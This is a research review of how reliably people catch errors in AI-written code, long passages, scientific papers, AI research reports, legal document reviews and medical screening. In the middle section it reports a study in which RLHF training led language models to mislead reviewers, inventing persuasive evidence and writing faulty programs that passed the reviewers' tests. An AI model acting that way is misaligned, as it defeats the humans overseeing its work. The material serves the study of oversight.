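One proposal for reducing the work of checking AI-written programs is to have people review short assertions instead. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of a program's result, and the program reports an error if it is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, short functions that each came with one AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The incorrect assertions were mistakes AI models had made on their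 own, and the researchers knew which assertions were correct.

The programmers recognized 49% of the incorrect assertions (the recall) and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). Tossing a coin would have given about the same recall but twice as many false alarms. The programmers could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, but they leaned toward accepting assertions. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

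Some errors were much easier to catch than others. One function was supposed to check three conditions, and the incorrect assertion left one out. A reader can find this error by checking the conditions one at a time, and 75% of the programmers caught it. Another function listed the items that two lists have in common, without repeats, and the incorrect assertion was wrong when one of the lists contained duplicates. Only 10% caught this error, which requires a reader to think of a suitable pair of lists and work through what happens. Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

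Adding an explanation in English did not improve their accuracy. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made people more confident than having no explanation, and less accurate than having a complete one. Kaufman and colleagues also found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better. The results show that recall can be poor even when the material is only a few lines long. However, the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make different mistakes.

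Other recent experiments with AI-written code, or code that participants believed was AI-written, reveal less about recall:

- Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing files of about 77 lines with planted faults. People looked longer at code with a label saying that AI had written it, although people had written all of it. The researchers chose not to score whether anyone found the faults.
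- Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 people to choose between two AI-written repairs for each of four security flaws. Some switched their choice after hearing, falsely, that a person had written the other repair. This measures preference, not error-finding.
- *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes students working with AI code that contained planted bugs, most of them small and confined to one place.

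None of these experiments varied the length of the code. The nearest evidence comes from human-written programs. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines, which 29 developers reviewed. Without AI help, the developers found a median of half the planted problems. The odds of finding a problem were lowest in the two projects with the longest programs, but only one of the two differed reliably from the project used for comparison. The researchers did not set out to test length, and the programs also differed in subject and in the problems they contained.

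### How these experiments differ from ordinary review

Participants in these experiments reviewed code they had never seen before, usually without anyone to ask about it. A developer who knows a project would probably catch more, especially where an error conflicts with something elsewhere in the program. But the code also contained far more defects than usual. The small change in the experiment by Baum and colleagues had three in 31 lines, and one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". A reviewer whose last twenty changes were fine may not have as good a reason to keep looking as one who keeps finding defects. Unfamiliar code probably lowered recall and the frequent defects may have raised it, so the 59% and 35% are not estimates of what a working team would find.

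Of the 92 people who began the experiment by Baum and colleagues, 37 gave up during one of the large reviews, and on average they had done worse on the small review than those who finished. The 35% therefore probably overstates how well reviewers in general perform. The comparison between small and large changes still holds, because the same 50 people reviewed both.

The changes reviewed in these experiments are also shorter than those that cause most concern. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, the median participant spent 84 minutes on three reviews. Participants saw 490 lines for the largest change, about a quarter of the length of the pull request in the opening example. Reviewers who spend a whole day on a much longer change may tire in ways that such a session can't reveal.

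The larger changes also had more files, more complicated logic and a different mix of defects than the small one. Baum and colleagues suggest building artificial changes to separate these properties. A researcher could, for example, place the same faulty file among 4, 20 or 50 correct ones, vary its position, and give some reviewers the same time per file and others the same total time. Keeping the time per file constant would show whether length alone makes reviewers miss more defects.

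## Experiments with hurried readers, non-experts and experts

Researchers can separate the effects of too little time and too little knowledge more easily when reviewers read prose than when they read code. Almost any adult can follow a short story, so researchers can recruit people who have all the knowledge they need and restrict only their time.

### Forty-five seconds with a long passage

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison while building a reading test for language models. They hired 22 writers, half of whom had taught English or literature, to write four-option multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words. Writers earned a bonus for questions that careful readers answered correctly and hurried readers got wrong. A pool of 45 online workers, who had all passed a reading test, then answered the questions with and without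 a time limit.

Under the time limit, workers could study the question and its options as long as they liked before revealing the passage. They then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer. A person reading at ordinary speed covers about 160 words in 40 seconds. Without the limit, a worker read one passage carefully and answered all 20 questions about it, which took most of an hour.

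Hurried workers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time and unhurried workers 91.2%. If workers who didn't know an answer guessed evenly among the four options, the hurried workers knew about 31% of the answers and the unhurried ones about 88%. The same pool of people answered the same questions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

The 91.2% is slightly inflated because the unhurried workers' own votes helped set the answer key and the researchers dropped anyone whose accuracy fell below 75%. But when three new readers answered each of 367 questions, their majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time, so the key seems sound.

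Pang and colleagues also report that unhurried readers, again scored by majority vote, got 89.1% on the harder half of the questions. Comparing this with the hurried workers' score on the same half would be misleading, because the researchers defined a hard question as one that most hurried workers got wrong. Any questions chosen that way would show a large gap, partly because they include some that the hurried workers got wrong by bad luck.

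Hurried workers improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the writers were getting feedback on how to defeat them. The workers probably improved because they found better ways to search. Reviewers with very little time can therefore still gain a lot by choosing well where to look.

How much of the passage a question requires seems to explain little of its difficulty. Unhurried workers judged that 26% of the hard questions and 22% of the easy ones required at least a third of the passage, although they often disagreed about these ratings.

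The unhurried workers had an hour for 20 questions, which is only about three minutes per question, four times what the hurried workers had. They read the passage once and drew on that reading for every question, while the hurried workers faced a new passage each time. Similarly, a reviewer with twenty claims to check in one document may lose less time than expected by reading it properly.

### Three minutes with a persuasive answer

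Reviewers of AI work usually see a proposed answer, often with an argument for it, rather than a question alone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using the same passages that researchers have used to test debate.

Each question was reduced to two options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A model picked one and argued for it. Thirty-five fluent readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In another task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program solved a difficult problem, and could run it on their own test cases. The reviewers judged answers from the model before and after training, without knowing which version wrote them.

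| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of wrong answers that reviewers approved** | | |
| Passages, model trained on ratings of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| **Share of all verdicts that were wrong** | | |
| Passages, model trained on ratings of this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
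| Passages, model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues summarize the first and third rows as increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers approved about 60% more of the wrong answers in both tasks. The paper calls these approvals false positives, but they are errors that reviewers missed. Recall, the share of wrong answers that reviewers caught, therefore fell from 70% to 52% on the programs and from 59% to 35% on the passages, where readers judging the model trained on ratings of the task caught fewer wrong answers than random guessing would have.

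Training barely changed how often the model was right, but reviewers' approval rose by 6 to 14 points. The reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but nine of the ten still made more mistakes in judging them.

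The people and the time they had stayed the same, but the material became harder to judge. On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people check for first, which is the selection effect that Bowkis and colleagues predict. The programs were also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. In one example, a faulty program passed every test that the reviewers wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's faulty program passed 58% of the full set, but the reviewers' tests could expose it quickly.

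For the programs, the researchers trained the model with a reward that stood in for human approval. In a pilot, reviewers had written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest available tests. This reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as the reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting model misled people far less often. The problem seems to have come more from the weak reward than from reinforcement learning itself.

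Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits or the reviewers' skill, so their results can't show how much an extra half hour would have helped. They also used small models from 2023, and the effect may be much larger or smaller with current ones.

### Half an hour outside one's field

In *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues tested people who had plenty of time but lacked the relevant knowledge. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions in their own subjects. Others who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the same subject answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the subject answered 34% correctly, although they averaged more than 30 minutes per question and could search the web freely.

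Guessing alone yields 25% with four options. Correcting for guessing as before suggests that outsiders knew the answer to about 12% of the questions and specialists to about 53%. Neither length nor hurry explains the outsiders' result, because the questions are short and half an hour is forty times what the hurried readers of stories had. The result looks much more like the limit that missing knowledge puts on recall. Outsiders might have done better with a week per question, but nobody tested this.

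The gap is wider than it would be for everyday technical questions, because the question writers tried to stump people who had a search engine. The specialists' score rises to 74% if one discounts clear mistakes that they recognized afterward, so on perhaps one question in eleven they knew enough to answer correctly but still got it wrong.

Answering a question is also different from checking someone else's answer. An explanation might teach an outsider enough to judge the answer, but if it is wrong and persuasive, it might leave them worse off than if they had seen only the question. The readers who did worse than a coin toss had a passage containing the answer, which an outsider to a scientific field often lacks.

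### Referees and planted errors

Specialist knowledge does not ensure that a reviewer finds most of the errors in a paper. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, asked 607 referees of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to review three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method that the researchers had planted. On average, the referees reported 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on scientific publishing, adds that they reported only about one of the five minor errors.

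A referee who has found a fatal flaw may reject the paper without listing its other errors, so these figures probably understate what some referees noticed. But this can't be the main reason the figures are low, because referees who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop and reported even fewer errors.

Some errors were much easier to find than others. Referees most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected the paper reported this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Journals usually consult several referees. If each referee found 29% of the errors and their misses were independent, three referees would together find 64%. The real figure is probably lower because the errors differed so much in difficulty.

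The referees were not in a great hurry. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools trials of this kind, reports that *BMJ* referees took an average of 117 minutes with training and 109 without. Some may have lacked knowledge of randomized trials, since Houghton notes that not all of them would have been familiar with such trials. If so, a short course did not teach them enough to make much difference, because Schroter and colleagues found that a workshop or a self-study package had only a slight effect on the number of errors referees caught. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, likewise concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

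### Specialists checking AI research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists judge claims in deep research reports, which AI systems write after searching many sources. Unlike a paper under peer review, whose authors vouch for it, such a report can contain hundreds of claims that no person has checked.

They recruited doctoral students who had published as first author in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist wrote six research questions in their own specialty, received AI reports on them and chose the three reports they felt most confident they could check. The main test set has 15 reports, which implies only five specialists. The specialists judged about 40 claims from each report, mostly claims that were important to its argument or that an AI checker had flagged as possibly wrong.

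Among these claims were 143 hidden tests. The researchers made 120 of them by altering real sentences from the reports to copy mistakes they had seen AI systems make:

- Errors in collecting evidence, such as an invented reference or a finding credited to the wrong paper.
- Errors in analyzing it, such as reversing cause and effect or merging two separate facts into a misleading one.
- Errors in generalizing from it, such as dropping a qualification or extending a result to another field.

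A person then confirmed that each alteration introduced an error. The other 23 were narrow true claims, such as a single statistic. An AI model and then a person checked these claims against the cited source. The researchers aimed for one true claim to every four false ones but ended up nearer to one in six. The specialists knew that the material contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

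Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Because most of the hidden claims were false, someone who rejected every one would have scored 84%. The specialists had no reason to expect so many false claims, since only 27% of the claims that the researchers had not altered lacked support.

The total implies that recall was between 53% and 73%, probably nearer the lower figure. The specialists caught 64 of the 120 false claims (53%) if they accepted all 23 true ones, and 87 (73%) if they wrongly rejected all 23. A specialist who caught 53% of errors and raised no false alarms would be right about 87% of the time on the unaltered claims, so the 60.8% should not be taken as the accuracy of expert review in general.

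In an earlier pilot, Huang and colleagues observed that people concentrated well on the first several claims of a report and then got worse. Small mismatches in expertise also mattered. A researcher who specialized in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and less accurate on a report about connecting such models to search, though both topics are in the same broad field. Second reviewers from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. Huang and colleagues give no figures for these observations.

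### Auditing an AI checker

Huang and colleagues then had the specialists audit the verdicts of AI agents on the same claims. When an agent disagreed with the current verdict, it gave its evidence, and the specialist changed the verdict only if that evidence was stronger. They ran three audits, each with a more capable agent. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

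For the first audit, they also report who corrected or misled whom. Converted from percentages to numbers of claims, the results are as follows:

| Specialist's verdict | Agent's verdict | Right after audit | Wrong after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The specialists gave 87 right answers before the audit and 115 after it, while the agent alone gave 104. On the 63 claims where specialist and agent disagreed, the specialist's final verdict was right 51 times (81%). If the specialists had always sided with the agent, they would have been right 40 times (63%). They were clearly weighing the evidence, though they gave up 4 of the 23 correct verdicts that the agent disputed.

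Huang and colleagues conclude from such results that experts are more reliable as auditors than as labelers. The comparison is uneven, because an auditor chooses between two verdicts with an agent's evidence to hand, while a labeler has to find the evidence. The auditors were also looking at each claim for a second time, and by the last round perhaps a fourth. No group of specialists reconsidered its verdicts without an agent's help, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from looking again.

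The later rounds are even harder to interpret because the specialists became more familiar with the reports and evidence while the agents improved. The researchers say this familiarity is partly why the specialists got faster. AI agents also did better when they audited each other than when they worked alone, so combining two partly independent searches may explain much of the improvement without any special human talent for auditing.

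On 16 claims, the specialist and the first agent made the same mistake. Because they agreed, there was nothing to dispute, and the audit corrected none of these errors. Stronger agents later exposed some of them, but 13 of the 143 hidden claims still had the wrong verdict at the end.

Experts spent more than 400 hours checking 944 claims from 20 reports, including five computer science reports that the researchers' own team checked. That is about 20 hours per report for fewer than 50 claims, and a whole report may contain hundreds. The first round took 65.5% of the expert time spent on the main test set, and the three audits took the rest. Auditing every dispute may be unnecessary. In a simulation based on the recorded verdicts, checking a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 76.2% for a quarter.

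### Checkers that match snippets

Automatic fact-checkers usually break a sentence into small factual statements, search the web for each one and compare it with the short extracts that the search returns. Huang and colleagues tested four tools of this kind on the final version of their claims, and their accuracy was only 52% to 59%. About 59% of these claims were supported, so approving every claim would have done at least as well.

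The snippet checkers mainly raised false alarms. Two of them, SAFE and VeriScore, rejected 59% and 63% of the supported claims. Evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a document, and a checker that finds no matching snippet tends to treat the claim as unsupported. Splitting a sentence into smaller statements doesn't help if no snippet contains the relevant evidence.

A general research agent, GPT-Researcher, made the opposite mistake. It accepted 99% of the supported claims but also most of the unsupported ones, so its overall accuracy was only 69%. It seems to have counted sources on the right topic as support. The researchers' own agent, which summarizes whole documents and then queries each one in detail about the claim, was right 83% of the time at about $1.16 per claim. Its lead may be overstated, since the specialists had revised the answer key partly in response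 to the agent's disagreements with it. All these tools used the same 2025 model, GPT-4.1, and newer models would probably do better.

### Near-experts and deep experts

The pilot's reviewers had trouble outside their exact specialty, which raises the question of how close an expert's knowledge has to be to the material. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, compared near-experts with deep experts. Near-experts chose computer science questions in or near their own area from an existing list. Deep experts wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research. In both settings, the experts assessed AI reports that answered the questions, taking about 90 minutes for each set of three reports.

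The study does not measure accuracy. It measures how often the experts agreed with an AI judge about which of two reports was better, or that they were tied:

| Quality compared | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four qualities below | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Relevance of the paragraphs | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the points an answer needs | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Share of citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
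| Share of claims that have full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues infer that the AI judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. They suggest that people who know the literature expect more support for a claim, which is plausible, but the data are limited. The figures come from 60 comparisons by four near-experts and 75 by five deep experts, and the same people served in both roles. Even if every comparison were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about a third of the time. The questions also differed between the two settings, as did one of the AI systems that wrote the reports.

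In a follow-up, the researchers examined how experts respond when they learn that the judge disagrees with them. They took the ten questions with the most disagreement from each setting and showed the experts 151 passages whose relevance was in dispute, with the judge's reasoning where available. Experts insisted on their own answer about 15% to 17% of the time in both settings. In the remaining cases, near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion.

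A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the 151 decisions were independent (p = 0.004). But they came from at most five people, and one especially agreeable person could account for much of the difference. Near-experts may also be right to defer, for example when the judge has pointed out a connection they didn't know about, and the study has no answer key to show how often that happened. Still, the pilot for *DeepFact* found a similar tendency, with reviewers outside their exact specialty deferring to a colleague. If near-experts also defer to AI judges that are wrong, adding them as reviewers will raise agreement more than it raises recall.

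### Which results separate knowledge from time

The comparison by Pang and colleagues best isolates the effect of time, because the people and the questions stayed the same. *GPQA* does most to isolate the effect of knowledge, because everyone had ample time and short questions. The gap was 43 points for time and 31 for knowledge, but these figures can't show which matters more, because the question writers in both projects tried to widen the gap and different questions could reverse the order.

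The other experiments give less direct evidence. Wen and colleagues kept time and skill fixed and varied the material. Hwang and colleagues varied knowledge but did not measure whether the experts were right. The *BMJ* referees took as long as they liked, and nobody tested whether they would have recognized the errors they missed.

The specialists in *DeepFact* did get something close to such a test. When Huang and colleagues later showed them how each hidden claim had been made, they agreed with the intended verdict on 99.3% of the claims. This suggests that many of the misses came from failures of search or attention, though it doesn't prove that the specialists had the necessary knowledge all along, because an error is easier to recognize once someone has pointed it out. Lack of time may also have contributed. The researchers estimate that a difficult claim can take hours, but the first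 round would have averaged only about 25 minutes per claim even if all 400 hours had gone into the main test set.

The reading formula predicts that experts gain more than outsiders from extra time. None of these studies gave both groups the same long document under both a short and a long time limit, which would test this prediction.

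## Document review in law and medicine

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the case when the other side asks for them. Reviewers have to pick these out of perhaps a million emails and files. Medical researchers do similar work when they write a systematic review, a summary of all the studies on a question. A database search gives them thousands of titles and abstracts, and screeners discard the irrelevant ones before anyone reads the full papers.

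Most of these documents are short, and reviewers make only one judgment about each, so length here mainly means the number of documents in the collection. Recall is the share of relevant documents that reviewers find, and a false alarm is an irrelevant document that they accept.

### How often legal reviewers agree

When the phone company Verizon was buying its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice asked for documents about the deal. Over four months, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2009), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two teams of five experienced reviewers re-review a random sample of 5,000 documents about two years later, without seeing the original decisions. Two commercial software systems also sorted the whole collection.

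| Compared with the original review | Agreement | Kappa | Share of the original's relevant documents also marked relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 76% | 0.16 | 49% |
| Team B | 72% | 0.15 | 54% |
| Software system C | 83% | 0.25 | 46% |
| Software system D | 84% | 0.29 | 53% |
| Marking everything irrelevant | 90% | 0 | 0% |

The kappas and the last row are calculated from counts that Roitblat and colleagues published. The original lawyers marked only about 10% of the documents relevant, so a reviewer who marked every document irrelevant without reading any would have agreed with them more often than either team or either system did. The two teams agreed with each other on 70% of the documents, with a kappa of 0.24.

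Oot, who was both a senior Verizon lawyer and one of the researchers, then decided the 1,487 documents on which the teams disagreed. Combined with the verdicts the teams shared, these decisions counted 955 documents as relevant, of which the original lawyers had marked only 216. The original review had a recall of 23% if the final verdicts are right, while the final verdicts had a recall of 44% if the original review is right. The original lawyers may have used a narrower standard, and there is no answer key against which to check either set of verdicts.

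Roitblat and colleagues concluded that software can reasonably replace a second human review. Some of them had a commercial interest in that conclusion, since Roitblat worked at OrcaTec, an electronic-discovery company, and Kershaw ran a consulting practice. One of the systems was also trained partly on the settled verdicts.

Barnett and Godjevac's *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality* (2011) compares how five review providers and two law firms judged the same 28,000 or so documents for a company looking for a review provider. The analysis grouped the documents into 12,130 sets, each made up of an email and its attachments. All seven groups gave the same verdict on 43% of the sets, accepting 9% and rejecting 34%. At least one group accepted 66% of the sets, but all seven accepted only about one in seven of those.

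The 43% rate of unanimity is less bad than it looks, because unanimity gets harder with each added group. If the groups had assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions, they would have been unanimous on about 3% of the sets. On average, two groups agreed on 75% of the sets, and kappas for the pairs ranged from 0.34 to 0.70. The company never chose a winner because it did not trust either law firm's verdicts enough to use them as an answer key.

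### Opinion or error

Barnett and Godjevac think that relevance is a matter of degree and that each group draws the line in a different place. The strictest group accepted 23% of the sets and the most generous accepted 54%, which supports this view, but different thresholds explain only part of the disagreement. If all seven groups had ranked the sets in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line, they would all have accepted the strictest group's 23%, rejected the 46% that the most generous group rejected, and disagreed on the remaining 31%. They actually disagreed on 57%, so on at least another 26% they must have ranked the sets differently or made mistakes.

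Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, tested the reliability of document review with data from TREC, a research contest run by the US standards agency NIST. Law students and professional reviewers had judged whether emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, matched seven mock requests for documents. The competing teams could appeal any verdict to the senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for that request. They appealed nearly 3,000 verdicts, and the senior lawyers overturned 89% of them.

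Most of the overturned verdicts appear to have been errors rather than matters of opinion. Grossman and Cormack had expected most to be arguable, but one of them reread up to 50 overturned documents for each kind of verdict on each request, judged the senior lawyer clearly right on nearly 90% and clearly wrong on about 5%, and considered the remaining 5% arguable.

Some of the reviewers' mistakes are hard to excuse and can't be explained by the length or subject of the emails. A professional reviewer looking for documents about the destruction of records rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Another, looking for anything about fantasy football, rejected a message that read, "You owe $80 for fantasy football. When can you pay?"

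The number of misses that count as errors also depends on the guidelines. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), Grossman and Cormack sorted 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected on two of the requests. They judged 65% relevant on any reasonable reading and 4% arguable. The other 31% were relevant only under the senior lawyer's guidelines and would otherwise be differences of opinion. For example, the lawyer for the records request had counted automatic warnings that a mailbox was nearly full as relevant, since these ask people to delete messages.

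The test probably overstates the share of plain mistakes, because a team has more reason to appeal an obviously wrong verdict than an arguable one. The judging was also not independent, since Cormack's university had competed on four of the seven requests and Grossman had been the senior lawyer for another. Even the final authority was not consistent. When Grossman later reconsidered ten documents on which Cormack had disagreed or found the verdict arguable, without seeing the earlier verdicts, she repeated five, reversed three and called two arguable, though these were the hardest cases.

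Reviewers can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, cite an archivist who judged the same documents twice. Of the documents the archivist marked at least once, 60% to 81% were marked both times, depending on the category. In the studies they cite of two different professional reviewers, the overlap was 16% to 35%. The documents differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to differences between people, but some of the disagreement evidently comes from individual reviewers being inconsistent.

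### Difficulty and subject knowledge

Legal training made little difference to recall in an experiment with eight students. In *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, Wang (2011) had four law students and four library science students judge 100 documents, half of them relevant, for each of four TREC requests. Both groups found 65% of the relevant documents. The law students correctly rejected 88% of the others, compared with 82% for the library science students.

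All eight students found the same request easiest. It concerned transactions under an accounting standard that few of them could have explained, but its guidelines included a list of key terms. Most of the students worked fastest on this request, and they felt they could judge many of the documents correctly without fully understanding them. Written guidance can thus replace specialist knowledge when the task is to recognize that a document concerns a certain subject. A list of terms would be much less useful for deciding whether the transactions complied with the standard.

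Students were less accurate on the documents they marked difficult, but equally accurate on those they marked average and easy. Their difficulty ratings were therefore a useful guide to which verdicts needed rechecking, unlike the confidence of the programmers who judged AI-written assertions.

Wang found no reliable link between speed and accuracy. Faster students were more accurate on one request and less accurate on another. Extra time may still help, because the students chose their own pace and slowed down on difficult documents, where they made more mistakes anyway.

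### Software that ranks the documents

In technology-assisted review, people read a small part of the collection and software uses their judgments to sort the rest. In a common version, the software ranks the unread documents by how likely they are to be relevant. Reviewers read the top of the list, the software uses their judgments to rerank the rest, and the process repeats until reviewers are finding few relevant documents.

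Grossman and Cormack compared this approach with exhaustive reading on five of the TREC requests. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments, and the software-assisted teams read 1.9% of them on average. To estimate how the contest's reviewers would have done if they had read everything, Grossman and Cormack used those reviewers' first verdicts on a sample.

| Subject of the request | Recall with software | Recall without | Precision with software | Precision without |
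|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Accounting standard | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destruction of records | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Fantasy football | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| **Average** | **77%** | **59%** | **85%** | **32%** |

Chance could explain the difference in average recall but not in precision. The 5% precision in the first row mostly reflects the size of the collection rather than incompetence. The published figures imply about 2,500 relevant documents on prepaid deals, of which reviewers found about 1,900. If they also wrongly accepted a little over 4% of the other 834,000 documents, they would have had about 36,000 false alarms, roughly 19 times the number of relevant documents they found.

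Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven competing teams because those teams had done best, which favors software in the comparison. One team came from Cormack's university and the other from H5, a company that sells such searches. The choice is fair for showing that software-assisted review *can* beat exhaustive reading, as they claim, but it does not show that a typical product will.

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a test comparing human review with review by a language model. It used 45,004 documents from opioid litigation and two products from the software company Relativity. In one workflow, 24 people spent 1,123 hours reviewing documents in an order set by machine-learning software. In the other, a language model judged every document, and a lawyer spent 18 hours on the work. Both were scored against an expert's judgments of a random sample of 1,000 documents, 73 of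 which were relevant. The language model had higher recall than the human team (88% against 64%) but lower precision (29% against 39%). *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's own site by Keeling, one of the Redgrave researchers, describes the language model workflow as faster and less likely to miss relevant documents.

Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed the data and found that the two figures measure different things. The ranking software had shown the human team 97% of the relevant documents, and the team then rejected about a third of those. Nobody filtered the language model's choices. Applying the team's verdicts to them would have given a recall of about 60%, slightly below the human workflow's 64%.

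They also compare the two tools without a human filter. The ranking software has a recall of 97% and the language model 88%, but the higher figure means little because the ranking software hands over 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. A more useful comparison is between the language model and their own method, which learned from 2,000 of the team's verdicts and performed roughly as well. They have an interest in that result, though the data are available for others to check.

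The human team accepted about 124 documents in the sample, compared with the expert's 73, but still rejected a third of the documents the expert accepted, so it wasn't simply stricter than the expert. These data can't show whether the team misunderstood the standard, read carelessly or held a defensible view of its own.

The team did not discover the problem. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the team's quality check sampled only the documents the software had set aside, not those that people had read and wrongly rejected. The result indicated that the review had caught 100% of the relevant material. Lawyers were also overconfident in a 1985 study of keyword searches, described by Roitblat and colleagues. They thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, three of whom work at Relativity, write in *Artificial Intelligence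 in Document Review* (2026) that courts have not settled how complete a review must be.

The answer key also had gaps. When the expert saw the language model's reasons for accepting 151 documents that he had rejected, he changed his verdict on ten. If those changes were right, his unaided recall was at most 73 out of 83, or 88%. Cameron objects that nobody established whether the model's reasons were correct or only persuasive, and that nobody tried to persuade the expert to reject documents he had accepted.

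In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), lawyers and billing specialists checked legal invoices line by line, a task closer to finding errors. The best language models reached an F-score of 81%, compared with 43% for the best group of people. An F-score combines recall and precision and lies nearer to the lower of the two.

### One screener or two

Medical researchers have measured the value of a second reviewer more directly. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020) reports a randomized trial in which 280 volunteers from 60 countries each received 100 abstracts about either a drug treatment or a public health topic. The volunteers worked on Cochrane Crowd, a website where members of the public help with systematic reviews. About 12 people screened each abstract, according to *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, a poster about the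 trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues. The correct answers came from two published systematic reviews.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 86.6% | 20.8% |
| Two screeners, as measured | 97.5% | 31.3% |
| Two screeners, if their mistakes were independent | 98.2% | 37.3% |

The last row is based on the assumption that a pair accepts an abstract if either person does, which is consistent with the rise in false alarms. Since one screener misses 13.4% of the relevant studies, two independent screeners would both miss 0.134 × 0.134, or 1.8%. The measured figure was 2.5%. Two screeners can be expected to miss some of the same studies, because some are harder to judge than others, but the difference is well within the trial's margin of error.

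Screeners wrongly flagged the same abstracts more often than chance can explain. Apparently some irrelevant abstracts look relevant to nearly everybody, so a second screener adds fewer new false alarms than if screeners erred independently.

A second screener therefore caught about four-fifths of what the first had missed. In a search that returns 10,000 abstracts, 100 of them relevant, a second screener would add about 11 relevant studies and about 1,040 irrelevant ones. Researchers can discard the irrelevant studies when they read the full papers, but a relevant study rejected from its abstract is usually lost.

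In the Verizon sample, Team A found 49% of the documents that the original lawyers had marked relevant, Team B found 54%, and together they found 72%. If their misses had been independent, they would have found 76%. The second team added a good deal here too, but the two teams together still missed more than a quarter of the relevant documents. Two reviewers do as well as those in the medical trial only when each is fairly reliable alone.

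Experienced screeners often do better than the volunteers did. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (2019) combines four evaluations, covering 23 rounds of screening by single reviewers, and excludes students and beginners. According to *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* (2023), the reviewers in those rounds missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. A team that relies on one screener therefore takes a considerable risk, which depends on the screener and the topic.

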